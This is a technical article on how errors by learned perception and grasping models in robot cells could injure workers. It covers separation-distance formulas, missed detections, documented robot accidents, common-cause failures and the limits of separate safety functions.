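Töper and colleagues tested one such network, Contact-GraspNet, on three car parts without training it on them. It succeeded in 450 of 986 attempts, or 45.6%, and in only 29.8% of attempts on the part with the most complex shape. The gripper had to reach in to different depths at different points on that part, but the network doesn't predict depth. The paper doesn't report the scores of the failed grasps, so it is unclear how many of these errors were confident.

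The system based on computer models succeeded in 99.1% of its attempts on the same parts, but it stopped when it found no safe grasp, leaving almost half of the parts in the bins. A combination of the two emptied every bin, with success rates of 84% to 92% when an engineer had marked the first grasps by hand. Much of the difference between 99% and 84% comes from attempting the difficult grasps that the model-based system skipped.

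*Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) tested a grasp-scoring network trained on computer-generated depth data on 40 new household objects, and 68 of the 69 grasps that the network classified as robust succeeded. This is good evidence that unfamiliar objects do not always produce confident errors, although household objects on a table are easier to grasp than tangled parts in a deep bin.

Scores can also remain useful for ranking when they are no longer accurate as probabilities. *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments* (2026) examines networks that predict whether an arm can reach a grasp without a collision. In unseen scenes, their AUROC fell by 0.14 to 0.20 and their calibration worsened, yet in each of the 18 tests at least one of the five top-ranked grasps worked. A robot can cope with such scores if it checks several candidates with a motion planner, but it may not cope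 if it acts on any score above 0.9.

*Grasp-HGN* (2025) reports that a specialised model for choosing the type of grasp was overconfident and needed calibration. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model that planned a robot's actions sometimes proposed impossible ones, such as picking up the table. The network that estimated each action's value gave some of these proposals high scores, and the robot selected them. Scores from several networks trained for the same job differed about ten times as much on such proposals as on familiar ones, so a large difference could expose the error.

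### Which failures the robot notices

In 30 runs of 30 minutes each, the bin-picking system Pickalo emptied most of a bin of about 350 metal parts, with a median rate of 600 picks an hour and a median success rate of 97%. At those rates, 18 or 19 attempts would fail every hour, or nearly 150 in an eight-hour shift.

Robots soon detect many of these failures. Pickalo monitors the position and speed of the gripper's fingers, and if a part slips, the arm retracts and the camera takes another picture. But the researchers counted a pick as successful if the part reached the second bin "regardless of its final pose". A part that arrived backwards counted as a success, so the 97% figure can't be compared directly with the insertion results.

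Different sensors would catch different failures. The table shows what each can be expected to notice, given what it measures.

| Failure | Finger position or suction | Weight | Force during insertion, or a test fixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed or dropped part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two tangled parts | Often not | Yes | Usually |
| Part held backwards | Not if both ends have the same width | No | Yes, if it fits only one way |
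| Similar part of the wrong type | Only if the width differs | Only if the weight differs | Only if the fit differs |

In the Mercedes-Benz tests, finger position didn't show when the gripper had lifted two tangled parts, so the researchers had to put them back by hand.

This gap also affects what the system learns. The system records how often each grasp succeeds and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate. The upper limit is 79% after one failure in one attempt and 66% after two failures in two attempts. The system stops using a grasp once this limit falls below 75%, so two initial failures block it. Real outcomes are more reliable than a network's first guess, but if the sensor wrongly registers a tangled pair as a success, the grasp's rating goes up.

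### Straight from image to motion

Newer systems can replace the whole sequence with one network. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It is a type of robot foundation model, a broadly trained model that engineers can adapt to many tasks. A VLA doesn't have to produce a separate pose or list of grasps for an engineer to check.

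In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs in simulation. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five models almost always went to where the requested object had been during training. The best model, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

π0.5 had located the object, but a remembered location usually determined where the robot moved. Inside the model, the words naming the object were linked to its new place in the image, but the instruction also influenced the movement by a direct route that bypassed the image. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the object 29 times in 200. Blocking the direct route raised this to 64, and blocking the route through the image reduced it to zero.

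In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object 199 times out of 200 even with the direct route blocked. A test in a familiar layout would therefore miss the problem, because the remembered and real positions are the same. If a factory moves a bin to the other side of a bench, such a model might reach for the old position, where a worker's hands could now be. In a related test, strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%, but most attempts still failed.

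Removing the object may not stop the arm. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model told to pick up salad dressing carried out the grasp in empty air after the researchers removed the bottle. These models also don't reliably adjust to weight. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) reports that two models lifted an object faster when it looked heavier, whereas people lift heavy objects more slowly.

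Whether a VLA provides a confidence score depends on its design. Some models build movements from a fixed set of action codes and give each code a probability. Zollo and Zemel (2025) found in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* that VLA confidence was miscalibrated, and they proposed averaging it over several wordings of the instruction. But many leading models, including π0.5, use flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a continuous movement. These models don't naturally give a probability for the action they choose.

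*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adds a confidence score by measuring how well successful demonstrations cover the current situation. It assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to each moment of each demonstration, and trains a small network to predict the list from the VLA's internal features. Because the lists are random, the network's best prediction for a situation that occurs n times is the average of its n lists. The expected mean square of that average is 1/n, so the network's output has a mean square of about 1 for a situation that occurred once and about 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times.

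A second step uses recorded successes and failures to convert these values into a probability of success. In simulation, these probabilities were more accurate than those from other methods, including under changed conditions. Handing control to an expert when confidence was low also raised the success rate. The method assumes that the robot is more likely to succeed in familiar situations, which could be wrong if an arm moves smoothly towards an object's old position.

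*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, assessed how ready robotic foundation models are for factories. It checked papers on 324 models against 149 criteria covering safety, speed, reliability and other industrial needs. The highest-scoring model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 criteria, for a score of 0.12. Only 3.4% of the models met at least one criterion for safety and compliance.

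The survey assessed published papers, not working robots. A language model, GPT-5.1, made all 48,276 decisions and rejected any criterion that a paper didn't clearly support. On three papers that an expert also assessed, GPT-5.1 missed 22.6% of the criteria the expert considered fulfilled and wrongly accepted 1.9% of the rest. The scores are therefore probably somewhat low, though the expert's count for Gemini Robotics 1.5 was also 18. A low safety score means that a model's developers have published little evidence that it could protect anyone by itself, though the model isn't necessarily dangerous in a cell with separate protection.

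## How a wrong prediction becomes an injury

A wrong prediction injures someone only if the arm, or a part it is carrying, hits or traps them before another safeguard stops it. This can happen when the network misses a worker or mistakes a hand for a bracket, or when the robot grips a bracket badly. Repeated false alarms can also contribute if they lead staff to bypass the protection.

### The distance a robot needs to stop

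Speed and separation monitoring works only if the robot starts braking while the person is still far enough away. The specification ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for this protective separation distance, S_p. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the formula now stands in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, which is normative, meaning that it contains requirements and not just advice:

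S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms cover movement. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* calculates them from the speeds at which the person and robot approach each other, the system's reaction time and the robot's stopping time. It assumes the robot brakes at a constant rate, so its average speed while stopping is half its initial speed. The table applies this to an example cell in which a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

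| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | How far a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor registers it | Assumed | 0.20 |
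| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Assumed | 0.10 |
| **S_p** | **Protective separation distance** | **Sum** | **1.19** |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's own movement. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that the 1.6 m/s is a fixed walking speed from another standard, ISO 13855. For a reaching hand or arm the value is 2 m/s, which would raise the total to 1.35 metres. The same standard gives the intrusion allowance for a light curtain as C = 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. A curtain with d = 40 mm needs 208 mm, which is close to the allowance in the example. Nearly all of the position uncertainty comes from locating the person, since the error in a robot's own position is typically about 0.1 mm.

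Gentler assumptions give much shorter distances. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates a distance of only 0.35 metres for a small arm moving at 0.3 m/s, partly because it assumes that nobody in the small workspace approaches faster than 0.8 m/s. If a person approached at 1.6 m/s, the same arm would need 0.53 metres.

A learned detector lengthens the reaction time because it has to process each picture. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured this delay for four learned methods of finding people or body parts near a KUKA arm. They flashed a light bulb to stand in for a person entering the area and timed how long the arm took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to do most of its processing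 twice. Designers have to use the worst delay in the formula, not the typical one, and in the illustrative cell every extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres.

### When the network misses a person

The formula allows for a slow detector and for small errors in position, but not for a detector that misses someone. Suppose the network stops detecting a worker for half a second just as they reach the protective distance of 1.19 metres. The controller receives no warning and keeps the arm at full speed, so the worker and the arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s. They would collide after about 0.46 seconds, before the network detected the worker again and before the arm began to brake.

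Shorter gaps use up part of the margin. In the example, 0.3 metres of the distance allows for intrusion and position errors. A gap of 0.12 seconds, only three or four frames at 30 frames a second, would use up all of it. The road detector that Yang and Wang tested lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in low sun. At that rate, a 12-frame gap would last 0.4 seconds and reduce the distance by 1.04 metres.

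An engineer can plan for short gaps by counting them as extra reaction time. Allowing for half a second would increase the distance from 1.19 to 2.49 metres, which many factories would struggle to find room for. The extra distance only helps if the network eventually detects the person, so no distance would protect a worker lying under a conveyor in a position that the network never recognises.

A network can also find the person but put them in the wrong place. Some controllers use the measured distance S to calculate how fast the arm may move towards the person. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the formula

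v_max = √(v_h² + (a_s T_r)² − 2a_s(C − S)) − a_s T_r − v_h

where v_h is the person's speed, a_s is the arm's deceleration, T_r is the reaction time and C now covers all the uncertainty in sensing. With the example's values (a_s = 3.33 m/s² and C = 0.3 metres), a worker at 1.19 metres allows a speed of 1 m/s. If the worker is really at 0.69 metres and the software places them half a metre too far away, the arm still moves at 1 m/s, although the formula would allow only 0.36 m/s at the true distance.

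Software that fills in or averages depth readings can cause such errors. For example, Bricher and Müller's system averages the depth over a small window around each joint, and that window could include some of the wall behind a thin wrist.

### When a person disappears and the robot restarts

Once the arm has stopped for someone, that person is already inside the protective distance. If the cell restarts automatically as soon as the area seems empty, a missed detection can start the arm right beside them. For example, a worker steps up to the bench, half a metre from the gripper, and the arm stops. The worker then bends down to pick up a screw, and the network stops detecting them. If the arm restarts and moves towards the worker at 1 m/s, it will reach them in little more than half a second.

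A death in Washington State in 2015 followed a similar sequence, though the report on it mentions no learned model. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a summary by state investigators, describes a driverless forklift in a water-bottling plant. The forklift stopped and sounded an alarm whenever its sensors detected an obstacle. Investigators believe the obstacle was a strip of plastic wrap and that a worker bent or knelt under the raised forks to remove it. He was probably outside the area the safety sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed its task and the forks came down on him.

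The manufacturer's manual told workers to press the emergency stop first, after which someone would have had to reset the vehicle by hand. Requiring a manual reset after every stop, not just emergency stops, would protect a person the sensors had missed, provided that whoever pressed the reset button could see the whole area. But automatic restarts save time, and a camera that can tell when people have left is attractive partly because it allows them. A plant that gives up manual resets to save time depends on the detector when a worker may be closest to the arm.

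Unexpected restarts still injure people. OWHSP, the work health and safety prosecutor in Queensland, Australia, reports that a robotic arm at a food packaging manufacturer reactivated in January 2025, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. The company had no procedure for isolating the machine from power, and no safeguard that put the arm in a safe state before people went in. A court fined the company 125,000 Australian dollars in July 2026. The published summary doesn't explain why the arm reactivated.

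### When the robot takes a hand for a part

When a network misses a person, the arm reaches them only if they are in its path. But if the network labels a gloved hand "bracket", the hand becomes the target and the motion planner steers the gripper to it. The arm will probably slow down before grasping, so the first touch may be light, but the gripper then closes on the fingers and the arm pulls them away from the bench.

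A correct label can also lead to an injury. If a worker is holding a bracket over the bin, the network may correctly detect the bracket, and the robot may close its gripper on both the bracket and the worker's thumb. A detector trained only to find brackets has no output that indicates whether someone is holding one.

If the robot is allowed to touch people, contact limits determine how much harm it can do. ISO/TS 15066 sets maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. The limits are higher for transient contact, in which the arm strikes a body part that is free to move away, than for quasi-static contact, in which the arm clamps a body part against something solid.

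*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* also gives a formula that turns a force limit into a speed limit:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the masses of the robot and the body part that take part in the collision. The formula treats the flesh as a spring. The energy of the collision compresses the spring, and the robot must move slowly enough that the force at greatest compression stays below F_max.

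For example, with a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, a robot mass of 10 kg and a hand mass of 1 kg, the speed limit is 0.79 m/s. If the hand is resting against the bench, it can't move away, so it behaves as if it had an enormous mass. The term 1/m_h drops to almost zero, and the speed limit falls to 0.24 m/s, less than a third of its previous value, with the same force limit.

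Clamping is more dangerous than this calculation suggests, because the formula includes only the energy the arm had when it made contact. The force of a free impact lasts only a moment, but in a clamp the motors can keep pushing until the controller detects the resistance. The worker can't step back, and an arm that stops without backing away may still hold the hand in place.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents in which robots injured workers in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Workers were caught or crushed in 191 of them (52%), and another 134 (36%) were collisions. Hands and fingers were injured most often, in 113 cases.

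Robots that adjust their speed to the nearest body part can also move too fast if they misidentify that part. Bricher and Müller's arm moves faster when the nearest part tolerates contact well, and their framework cut task time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. If the network labels a face as a hand, the arm could approach the face at a speed meant for a hand. The researchers present the system as a feasibility study, not as something a factory could install for safety.

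### Dropped, thrown and badly held parts

A picking error can injure someone even if every person detector works perfectly. The separation formula keeps the worker away from the arm, but a loose part can cross the gap. Suppose the arm is swinging a 2 kg bracket sideways at 2 m/s, 1.2 metres above the floor, when the bracket slips out of the gripper. It falls for about half a second and lands about a metre away, moving at more than 5 m/s. A fence might stop it, but a light curtain can't. Hard braking also puts extra load on the grip, so stopping for a worker could shake loose a badly gripped part.

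In the Korean data, flying objects account for 12 of the 369 accidents, or about 3%. In those 12, pieces of the robot or its tools came loose, so the figure doesn't measure how often robots throw the parts they are picking.

Sharp edges make an otherwise acceptable force dangerous. If a blunt surface presses on the skin with 100 newtons over 4 square centimetres, the pressure is 25 newtons per square centimetre. If a wrong pose estimate leads the robot to hold the bracket with a metal burr facing the worker, the same force might act on 0.1 square centimetres, raising the pressure to 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. This is why the limits cover pressure as well as force.

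*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Researchers fitted a lightweight KUKA arm with tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle, and drove them into soft materials, including lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. Even a light arm can therefore injure someone, and the injury depends partly on what the arm is holding and which way the object points.

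A badly held part also changes the shape of the robot, so an error in a process function can use up the margin of a safety function. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* calculates the space an arm could pass through while stopping, including the tool and the part attached to it. If the robot has gripped a bracket by the wrong end, the bracket might stick out 15 centimetres further than the software expects. The worker would then be 15 centimetres closer to the moving metal than the software calculated, which is half of the 0.3 metres that the example allows for intrusion and position errors.

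### False stops and bypassed protection

False detections do no direct harm, but they can add up quickly. A detector that checks 30 pictures a second checks 108,000 an hour. If it wrongly reports a person in one picture out of 100,000, an error rate that would look excellent in a test, it will stop the arm about once an hour. Where a full restart takes ten minutes, eight false stops would take 80 minutes out of a shift.

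Some stops are correct but unnecessary. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* notes that other robots and driverless carts also have to enter the workspace, for example to deliver parts. Bajrami and colleagues describe a trade-off in sizing the protective field. A large field lets the arm move fast, but more people walk into it on their way elsewhere. A small field causes fewer stops but forces the arm to move more slowly, unless it can brake harder, which heavy robots often can't. The best size depends on how many people pass by, which nobody knows when the cell is set up.

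Staff who face constant interruptions may cover a sensor, raise a threshold or find a way in that doesn't trigger a stop. They may also stop taking alarms seriously. At the bottling plant in Washington, employees said strips of plastic often set off the forklifts' alarms. Clearing one had probably become routine, which would help explain why the worker didn't press the emergency stop.

A British case shows that a safety bypass can last for years. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee* describes an automated bagging line at Deco-Pak, a garden supplies company in West Yorkshire. Within weeks of the line's installation in early 2015, someone had deliberately disabled or bypassed its safety systems, including fencing and a device that cut the power if anyone stepped inside. Senior managers received repeated warnings. In April 2017,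 a robotic packing arm crushed a 48-year-old worker to death after he tried to clean a sensor. Juries later convicted the company of corporate manslaughter and its owner of gross negligence manslaughter.

The prosecutors don't say why the company bypassed the protection, so the case isn't evidence that false stops led to the bypass. But it shows that a protective system can be out of use for two years while production continues. During that time, the system can't prevent any of the other errors from injuring a worker.

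According to Hartmann and colleagues, the revised Part 1 of ISO 10218 now includes risks from misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee. A supplier that knows its detector will stop the line every hour would struggle to argue that workers bypassing it was unforeseeable.

### The death in Goseong

The best-known story of a robot mistaking a person for a part comes from Goseong County, South Korea. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets at a vegetable packing plant pressed a man in his forties against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a robot company and was checking the robot's sensor.

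The claim that the robot mistook the worker for a box began with the police. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported the next day that police believed the sensor had recognised the man as a box. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot*, relaying a Yonhap news agency report, said slightly more cautiously that the robot "appears" to have malfunctioned and identified him as a box. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* and The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot* (2023) stated the confusion as fact in their headlines. The Telegraph article is now in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI.

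Two days after the death, the police gave a different account. *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, an Associated Press report by Kim, quotes the head of investigations at the local police station, who said the machine was not an advanced robot powered by artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets. A second police official, who spoke anonymously, said security video showed the man near the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered it. The official called the incident "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

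The later account is more credible because it draws on the video and explains what triggered the robot. If it is right, the sensor responded correctly to a real box, but the machine could not detect that a man was holding it. This is closer to the case of the worker holding a bracket over the bin than to that of a hand labelled "bracket".

The police statements therefore give no reason to think that a learned vision model was involved, and the first official's description is strong evidence against it. The statements don't identify the type of sensor. An equipment fault also remains possible. The Independent reports that the plant had postponed a test by two days because of problems with the sensor, and police told the Associated Press that they were investigating technical defects as well as human error. No final investigation report or court judgment appears to be public, so any account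 of the cause still relies on what police said in the first two days.

### Who gets hurt, and what the records leave out

The man in Goseong was checking a sensor, and the man at Deco-Pak had tried to clean one. Official data suggest that serious accidents often happen during this kind of work. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths in the national census of fatal work injuries. At least 24 happened while someone was maintaining the robot. The records specify the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

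The true share of deaths that happened during maintenance may be higher. Maintenance appears in 42% of the death records from the first half of the period and 73% of those from the second half. Layne suggests that the rise may partly reflect fuller descriptions. If so, some of the earlier deaths recorded without any mention of maintenance probably happened during it too.

The Korean figures are similar. Lee and colleagues attribute 43% of accidents to maintenance and 11% to installation or preparation. The other 46% happened while the robot was operating, but the researchers say these also involved abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the machine properly. Asia Business Daily cites official statistics of 355 casualties from industrial robots in South Korea from 2011 to 2020, including 29 deaths.

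Cutting the power and locking it off would prevent many such accidents, whatever the robot's sensors can detect, and Layne recommends it. The power can't always stay off while someone is adjusting a sensor, because they need to see the robot move. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces a US government summary of a death in March 2018. A 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor in a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the fix. The employee watched two complete cycles, entered the cell during the third, and was struck on the head.

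People doing maintenance often look unlike the people in a learned detector's training images. They crouch, lie down or lean into the machine, and the equipment hides part of their bodies. Maintenance, when robots have most often killed people, is therefore likely to be among the hardest situations for a detector. Camera-guided cells may also need more maintenance, since someone has to clean the lenses and realign the cameras.

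Less severe injuries, such as finger amputations, can happen even when a system detects the whole person. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 robot accidents that US employers reported as severe between 2015 and 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The study concludes that workplaces need guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. Jalayer and colleagues' results with gloves show how unreliable learned hand detection can be.

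None of these studies attributes an injury to a learned vision model. This is weak evidence that such injuries are rare, because the records would probably not reveal them and most of the data come from years when few factories used learned detectors near people.

Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, studied 1,076 claims, each described in one to three sentences. In 55% of cases the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they couldn't tell whether it was switched on. Their search terms included "machine vision", but their categories cover only whether the robot moved around, worked with people, was in a cage and was switched on.

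The study classifies 76% of the claims as collaborative, but it uses that word for applications such as welding and material handling, so the figure doesn't show that cobots caused most of the injuries. The claims also go back to 2001, when hardly any factories had cobots. The number of claims halved over the 20 years, but the team couldn't calculate an injury rate because it lacked reliable employee numbers.

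Recent records can be just as brief. Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, a Japanese list of workplace deaths, describes a June 2025 accident in one sentence. An agency worker on a welding line leaned between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment, was trapped, and died the following January. The entry doesn't mention whether the line had any sensor that should have detected the worker.

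The way officials classify causes can also hide a perception error. Lee and colleagues sort the direct causes of the Korean accidents into unsafe behaviour (237 cases) and unsafe conditions (132 cases). The largest group under unsafe behaviour, with 148 cases, is access to dangerous places or parts. If a network failed to detect a worker who walked up to an arm, the accident would fit this group. The record would describe what the worker did but might omit the missed detection.

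After a missed detection, the controller's log would record only that the area was empty, as it would if the worker had approached from outside the camera's view. To distinguish the two, an investigator would need the images from the seconds before the accident and the network's output and version, which many cells may not save. Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to injury reports. For a robot that relies on a learned detector, that number alone wouldn't identify the network that made the error, because a factory can retrain the network without changing the robot.

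## Whether a separate safety system contains the error

If a laser scanner stops the arm whenever someone comes near, it shouldn't matter whether the picking network mistakes a glove for a bracket. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, covers this arrangement, in which a conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls. The argument that it makes picking errors harmless has three premises:

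1. A safety function stops the robot before it can reach anyone.
2. That function doesn't depend on the picking model, or on anything that could make both fail at once.
3. Stopping the robot prevents every injury that a picking error could cause.

If all three conditions are true, picking errors can scrap parts and waste time, but they can't hurt anyone. A fully fenced cell comes close to meeting all three conditions. The bracket cell, where a worker takes parts from the arm, is a harder case.

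### What the argument gets right

With a separate safety function, nobody needs to know how often the picking model is wrong. The bin-picking system Pickalo failed about 18 times an hour, far too often for a safety device, since PL d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. But if a suitable scanner guards the cell, those failures don't affect whether the arm stops. That depends on the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes, whose failure rates engineers can calculate. The factory can replace the picking model with a VLA without redoing that part of the calculation.

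The scanner's protective distance still has to be right, and a picking error can change the distance required. A robot that lifts two tangled castings instead of one may take longer to brake. If the motion planner sets the arm's speed, a bad plan could also move it faster than the engineer assumed. The ordinary solutions are to calculate the distance for the heaviest load the gripper could lift and to have the safety controller enforce the speed limit regardless of the planner's output.

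One way to test whether the cell contains the error is to assume that the picking model sends the worst possible position and grip at the worst moment, then check whether the rest of the cell still protects the worker. If it does, no unfamiliar input can make the picking model dangerous. The cell fails the test if the worker is safe only because the model is usually right.

### Shared cameras, lamps and training data

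Suppose the bracket cell has one overhead camera, and two networks use its pictures, one to find brackets and the other to find people. The networks have a lot in common, even though they may look like separate systems on a diagram.

| What the two functions share | A condition that could defeat both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Grease on the lens, or a frozen image | Use a laser scanner for people |
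| Lighting | A failed lamp, or low sun through a window | Use a sensor that supplies its own light |
| Position calibration | A knock to the camera mount, which shifts people and parts alike | Mount the sensors separately and check them against fixed markers |
| Pretrained network | New gloves that its training images didn't include | Use a measurement that needs no training data |
| Computer | An overload that delays both outputs | Use a separate safety controller |

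Each of these is a potential common-cause failure, and even a small share of them changes the odds a great deal. Suppose the picking network and the person detector each fail in a fraction p of approaches to the bin, and a share β of those failures comes from a condition that defeats both. The probability that both fail is then roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each system fails in 1 in 1,000 approaches and the failures share no causes, both fail in one approach in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both fail in about one approach in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Nearly all of these double failures come from the shared cause, so making the independent failures rarer would hardly help.

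The glove is a particularly bad shared cause because it can make both networks fail at the same time. If both come from the same pretrained model, the features that lead the picking network to mistake a gloved hand for a bracket may also keep the safety network from recognizing it as part of a person. The gripper would then move toward the hand while the safety system failed to detect it.

A laser scanner removes most of these links. Both systems may still share a power supply, though a well-designed scanner stops the arm when it loses power. The same engineer may also have configured both from an outdated floor plan. Even an independent scanner protects nobody if someone has bypassed it, as happened with the protection at Deco-Pak.

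### Injuries that stopping doesn't prevent

The third premise is the weakest in a cell where people handle the parts. A light curtain can't stop a bracket that slips out of a moving gripper, and an arm that stops with someone's fingers in its gripper may keep holding them.

A separate safety system may also not prevent an injury when the robot hands over a part. The worker in the bracket cell has to touch the bracket to screw it onto the housing, so the safety function has to allow the worker close to the arm. If the robot has picked up the bracket by the wrong end, the worker may take hold of a sharp edge, even if the arm is completely still and every safety device is working.

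Other measures can contain these errors, but an engineer has to add them for each hazard. A solid screen catches thrown parts. A gripper with a mechanical spring can keep its hold when the power goes off, although that makes trapped fingers harder to free. The robot could place each bracket in a shaped holder that only accepts it the right way round, then withdraw before the worker reaches in. This last measure may help most, because it makes a wrong grasp a production problem again rather than a danger to the worker. However, the robot and worker would then work less closely together, which loses some of the benefit of a shared cell.

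### When the safety function is itself learned

A factory might want to replace the scanner with a learned person detector because the scanner also stops the arm for carts. It could instead keep the scanner and add the detector, but the result depends on how it combines the two signals.

| Rule for stopping the arm | Cart enters the field | Worker enters, but the detector misses them |
|---|---|---|
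| Scanner alone | Stops | Stops |
| Either device reports something | Stops | Stops |
| Both devices report something | Keeps moving | Keeps moving |
| Learned detector alone | Keeps moving | Keeps moving |

No row of the table shows a robot that keeps moving for the cart and also stops for the missed worker. A learned detector can prevent unnecessary stops only if it can overrule the scanner, but then the robot also keeps moving when the detector misses a worker.

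A compromise is to let the detector overrule the scanner only at a distance. The detector could decide whether the arm slows down for something in the outer warning field, while anything in the inner field always stops the arm. If the detector missed a worker, the scanner would still stop the arm once the worker reached the inner field. That field would have to be deep enough for the arm to stop from full speed, since the detector might have failed to slow it down, so the factory would save less space than hoped. Carts could pass through the outer field without slowing the arm, but they would still stop it if they entered the inner field.

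When a learned detector is the only protection, separating it from the picking model doesn't guarantee that it will contain that model's errors. Even a completely independent detector can make the same kinds of error. NeuraSafe's certificate shows that an assessor can accept such a device for lower-risk functions, but certification doesn't make the detector equivalent to a light curtain.

### Ten frames aren't ten chances

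A high frame rate can make up for an unreliable detector if its misses are independent of each other. A camera taking 30 pictures a second gives the detector ten attempts in a third of a second. If it misses a person in 1% of frames, the chance of ten independent misses in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

At 108,000 frames an hour, a run of ten misses would begin about 10⁻¹⁵ times an hour, even if someone were in view the whole time. That is about 100 million times lower than the strictest end of the PL d range, 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour.

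But the 1% is an average, and very different detectors can have the same average.

| How the misses occur | Misses per frame, on average | Chance of missing ten frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame has an independent 1% chance | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 approach in 200 involves an unfamiliar glove, which the detector misses in 90% of frames; the rate is 0.55% otherwise | 1% | About 1 in 570 |
| 1 approach in 100 involves an unfamiliar glove, which the detector misses in every frame | 1% | 1 in 100 |

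A test that reports only the miss rate per frame would give all three detectors the same score. The calculation in the first row works for random image noise, which changes from frame to frame. But the glove, the worker's posture and the overhead lamp stay the same over a third of a second, so a faster detector repeats the same mistake more times before the arm arrives.

The difference is enormous when set against PL d. Suppose workers reach into the cell ten times an hour, and in one approach in 1,000 somebody wears a glove that the detector misses throughout. The protection then fails once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for PL d. To get below the limit, such approaches would have to be rarer than one in ten million. (This compares sizes only, since the formal PFH_D calculation mostly counts hardware failures.)

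Repetition can help because people move, and a worker who turns slightly may suddenly score above the threshold. DGUV Forum (2025), a magazine of the German accident insurers, notes that tiny changes in conditions can sometimes have a large effect on an AI system's decision. This sensitivity can turn a missed detection into a correct one, but it also makes the system harder to validate. The article concludes that classical methods can't provide a rigorous safety proof for AI systems.

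Evidence suggests that real misses cluster. The road detector in low sun lost the pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, and the Honda hit the dummy wearing high-visibility workwear in all five night runs. Engineers should therefore count missed approaches rather than missed frames, and treat 500 pictures of one glove as closer to one test than to 500.

#### Why a second channel may agree with the first

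Duplicating devices has the same problem. Designers commonly meet the Category 3 rule on single faults by building a safety function with two channels. DGUV explains that if one channel develops a fault, the other still provides protection, and the system detects the fault and goes to a safe state.

Suppose two computers run the same person detector on the same images. If a memory fault corrupts one computer's output, the outputs differ and the arm stops. But if the detector misses a worker because it doesn't recognize their glove, both computers report an empty floor. The comparison detects no fault because both computers are working correctly, as the hardware calculation defines it. This architecture can meet the requirement for two channels and still leave the worker exposed to every silent error the detector makes.

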